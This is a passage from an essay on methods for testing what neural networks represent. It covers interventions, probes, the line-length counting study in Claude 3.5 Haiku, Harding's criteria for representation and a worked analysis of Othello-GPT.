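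That makes a linear φ look like the right restriction, and Sutter and colleagues recommend it where there is reason to think the network encodes the property linearly. They admit that they can't justify the restriction in general. Even the linear functions sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

Their experiments suggest a better safeguard, which is to test φ on sentences containing names that were absent from the sentences used to fit it. The non-linear function failed this test. Geiger and colleagues, one of whom helped to develop the swapping method, base their reply on this kind of generalisation. They accept the theorem, and they accept that in a minimal sense the network carries out every algorithm that fits, but they deny that every such fit explains what the network does. If a child solves the task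 by checking each pair and comparing the results, we expect the child to cope when arrows replace the faces, whereas we would have no reason to expect this if the child used a lookup table built from faces.

In their reply, Geiger and colleagues concede that causal role alone is not enough to pick out the useful representations, and that we also need to understand how the system learns. This is a reason to trace a structure's source before intervening on it. It also means that ordinary held-out examples aren't enough, because the non-linear functions generalised to new sentences with familiar names. The new examples have to differ from the old ones in whatever a lookup table would depend on.

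### Change a relation, not just a state

Swapping one internal state for another shows that later layers respond differently to different states, but not that they respond to any relation between those states. Each lock in a set, for example, opens to its own key regardless of how the keys relate to one another.

Suppose a network places towns A, B, C and D at 1, 2, 3 and 4 along some direction in activation space. When asked how far B is from C, it outputs "one stage". If an experimenter replaces C's position with D's, the output changes to "two stages". Later layers could produce this change by subtracting 2 from 4 or by looking up the answer for each pair of towns.

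Two other changes can help distinguish subtraction from a lookup. In the first, the experimenter moves C from 3 to 3.5. Subtraction would give 1.5, so the answer should shift part of the way towards "two stages". A lookup would probably keep giving "one stage" as C increased, then switch abruptly. In the second, the experimenter moves B and C together, to 2.5 and 3.5. Their difference stays the same, so a network that subtracts should give the same answer as before, while a lookup may not. The shifts have to be small, because activations far outside their normal range can cause strange behaviour for unrelated reasons.

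In an early result on relations, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that adding a single vector could turn various countries into their capitals. Williams contrasts this with experiments that change one activation at a time, because here the same step had a suitable effect from many starting points. The effect was inconsistent, and even when the vector did something, it often only moved the capital up the model's ranking of possible next words. The method failed less often for other relations, such as that between a verb and its past tense. Williams speculates that the model might work out the step from France to Paris and apply it to Poland. It is unclear whether language models are sensitive to distances in activation space more generally.

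### Counting characters along a curve

The study of line breaks gives a clearer example of later processing that uses geometry. In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters long, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs 9 characters with the space before it. Adding it would bring the line to 51 characters, so Claude 3.5 Haiku starts a new line. To get this right, the model has to keep track of the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word.

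The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe could still predict the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² doesn't show that the counts lie along a straight line. The ten features that follow the count each respond to a stretch of the curve, and Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells. Line widths lie on a similar curve.

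The model compares the two with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different places in the text. Some of these heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. A simplified version shows why that helps. Put the count c on a circle at an angle of 2c degrees, and the width w on another circle at 2w degrees. If a head turns the first circle forward by 2r degrees and takes the dot product of the two points, the result is

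cos(2(w − c − r)°)

This is largest when exactly r characters remain. For a width of 50 and a count of 42, a head with r = 8 gives cos 0° = 1 and a head with r = 20 gives cos 24° = 0.91, so the slow circle hardly distinguishes the two. At 10 degrees per character, the second value drops to cos 120° = −0.5, but the circle then repeats every 36 characters. A curve that twists through several dimensions can combine slow turns with fast ones. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such curves are the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinct.

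The same rotation works for a count of 42 on a 50-character line and a count of 92 on a 100-character line only because equal differences in count correspond, at least roughly, to equal turns. If the model had stored the counts in a scrambled order, it would have needed a separate rule for each pair. The arrangement of counts is therefore a much better candidate for an exploited correspondence than the circle of months, which Llama doesn't use for calendar sums.

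The researchers also replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for other counts. This changed where the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions. But this intervention still changes a state, and their evidence that the heads respond to the relation comes mainly from examining the heads' weights. A more direct test of that claim would be to move the count and the width forward together, which should leave the model's decision roughly the same.

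### Check the effect on success

An intervention can change what a network does without showing that the original structure helped. In Harding's test for use, the experimenter therefore removes information about one property, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the output gets worse.

It is hard to change one kind of information in a model's internal state without affecting the rest. In one of Harding's examples, BERT is given the sentence "The man with the children … at us" and correctly rates "waves" as more likely than "wave" to fill the gap. A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT no longer rates either verb as more likely. But if the same change also disrupted BERT's analysis of the sentence's grammar, the result doesn't show that BERT was using information about number. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly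 the same readings before and after the change.

Common methods only approximately remove a single property from an internal state. One method trains a linear probe to detect the property, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe can detect it. This can also remove other properties that share those directions, and a non-linear probe may still recover the target property. An intervention in an early layer may also have no visible effect because other parts of the network compensate.

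In the counting study, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the dimensions that carry the count and, for comparison, an equal number of random dimensions. Deleting the count greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. We would expect this if the model uses the count for line breaks and little else.

A test of this kind shows that information matters for one task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against including the task in the definition of representation, because explanations lose generality if a state represents something only relative to a task. This objection matters less for a test than for a definition, because an experimenter can repeat the test on several tasks and report how widely the result holds.

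### Compare rival contents

Even good evidence that a system uses a structure may not settle what the structure represents. Researchers have known for decades that a part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls the strike at prey. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about what it represents.

Researchers can decide between rival contents by finding cases where they predict different successes, as in Williams's proposal to move a model's activations towards the map or towards the text. Harding's control condition has the same purpose, and tests whether the experimenter can change one property while holding its rival fixed. Sometimes this is impossible because the two properties always occurred together in training. Harding accepts that it may then be genuinely indeterminate which of them the activations represent. That seems right for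 a network that has finished learning and never receives an input that separates them. On Ryder's account, the process that built the network might still settle the question, if somebody can say what that process was supposed to copy.

### Predict specific errors

A claim about what a structure represents should also imply when and how the system will go wrong, and what would correct the error. If BERT rejects the sentence about waltzes because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then moving its activations towards "noun", with everything else unchanged, should make it more likely to accept the sentence, and if it doesn't, the error has a different cause.

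Two accounts omit Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for beliefs, for which it already requires accuracy and use. *Representation in large language models* argues that a list of criteria doesn't need misrepresentation because neither representing nor misrepresenting explains anything by itself. The test is still worth running, but the prediction should name both the false state and the processing that acts on it, since only together do they produce a mistake. Predicted errors are especially useful because a lookup table fitted to a network's successes gives no basis for predicting its failures.

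Besides studying naturally occurring mistakes, Gurnee and colleagues constructed "visual illusions", character sequences that interfere with particular attention heads and so disrupt the model's tracking of its position in the line. A successful illusion supports the account of the mechanism in a way that another correctly placed line break would not.

### A trial run on Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In work released in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million weights, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board.

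**Vehicle.** Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square of the Othello board, to classify the square as black, white or blank. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, while linear probes did little better than chance. This raised the worry, also mentioned in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the non-linear probes might be computing the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model.

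In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well if they read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The earlier linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on both this and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when mt = 1. No weighted sum of m and t reproduces this product, so a linear probe can't compute the colour from them, even if the network holds both.

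One baseline for chance is a copy of the network with random weights, on which the non-linear probes were wrong 26.2% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a stricter baseline, which is how well one could predict the board from where players had placed discs, without working out which discs had changed colour. A linear probe for colour scores 0.745, below this baseline. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scores 0.986, which is 92% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score (this implies a baseline of about 0.82, if a perfect score is 1). The network's activations therefore reflect the changes of colour.

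**Data and objective.** A move is legal if it traps a line of "yours" between the new disc and one of "mine". This rule is the same for both players, whereas a rule about black and white would need two versions, so training on legal moves may favor the relative code. This is a plausible explanation, not an experimental result. One could test it directly by changing the games in the training data and predicting how the code would change.

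**Processing.** The experimenter can flip a disc in the network's activations by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for that square. The network then predicts moves that are legal on the edited board, even if illegal in the actual game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises this as two steps, in which the network updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

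*MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one variant of the game and edited the board for one variant with a probe from another. These edits worked almost as well as edits with the right probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. The overlap between the directions could explain this. If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, moving the state 5 units along one also moves it 5 × 0.6 = 3 units along the other, so a large enough push along the wrong direction can still produce the intended edit. A successful edit therefore shows that the push affected something the network uses, but not that the probe found exactly the right vehicle.

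All these edits change the states of squares. It matters to the game that three squares lie in a row, but the edits don't show where the network stores that fact. It may be in the relations among the squares' directions, or only in the weights of later layers. On present evidence, the network's board could be 64 separate indicators that later layers combine, which need not count as a structural representation.

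**Success.** The edits also provide much of the evidence that the network's normal success depends on its internal board matching the real one. When an edit makes the two differ, the network's moves fit the edited board instead of the real one. Deleting individual squares from the internal board and measuring the share of legal moves would show how much each square contributes.

**Rival contents.** This step has yet to be done. The main rival, which Vafa and colleagues' results suggest, is the coarser content that the current board is one of those that allow a given set of legal moves. To separate the two, an experimenter could edit the network's internal state to flip a disc whose colour doesn't affect the legal moves now but will after the next turn. If the network represents the whole board, its later predictions should change. If they didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because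 the network might recompute the board from the list of moves at each turn and so undo the edit.

**Errors.** None of these Othello studies reports the last step either, which would be to find positions where the probe misreads a square and use the misread board to predict which illegal move the network will favour. Correcting that square in the activations should make the illegal move less likely, as strengthening the signal for the right intersection did for the taxi. If the network still made the same illegal move, either the probe would have misread a board that the network represented correctly, or later layers would be making the error when they turn a correct board into a move.
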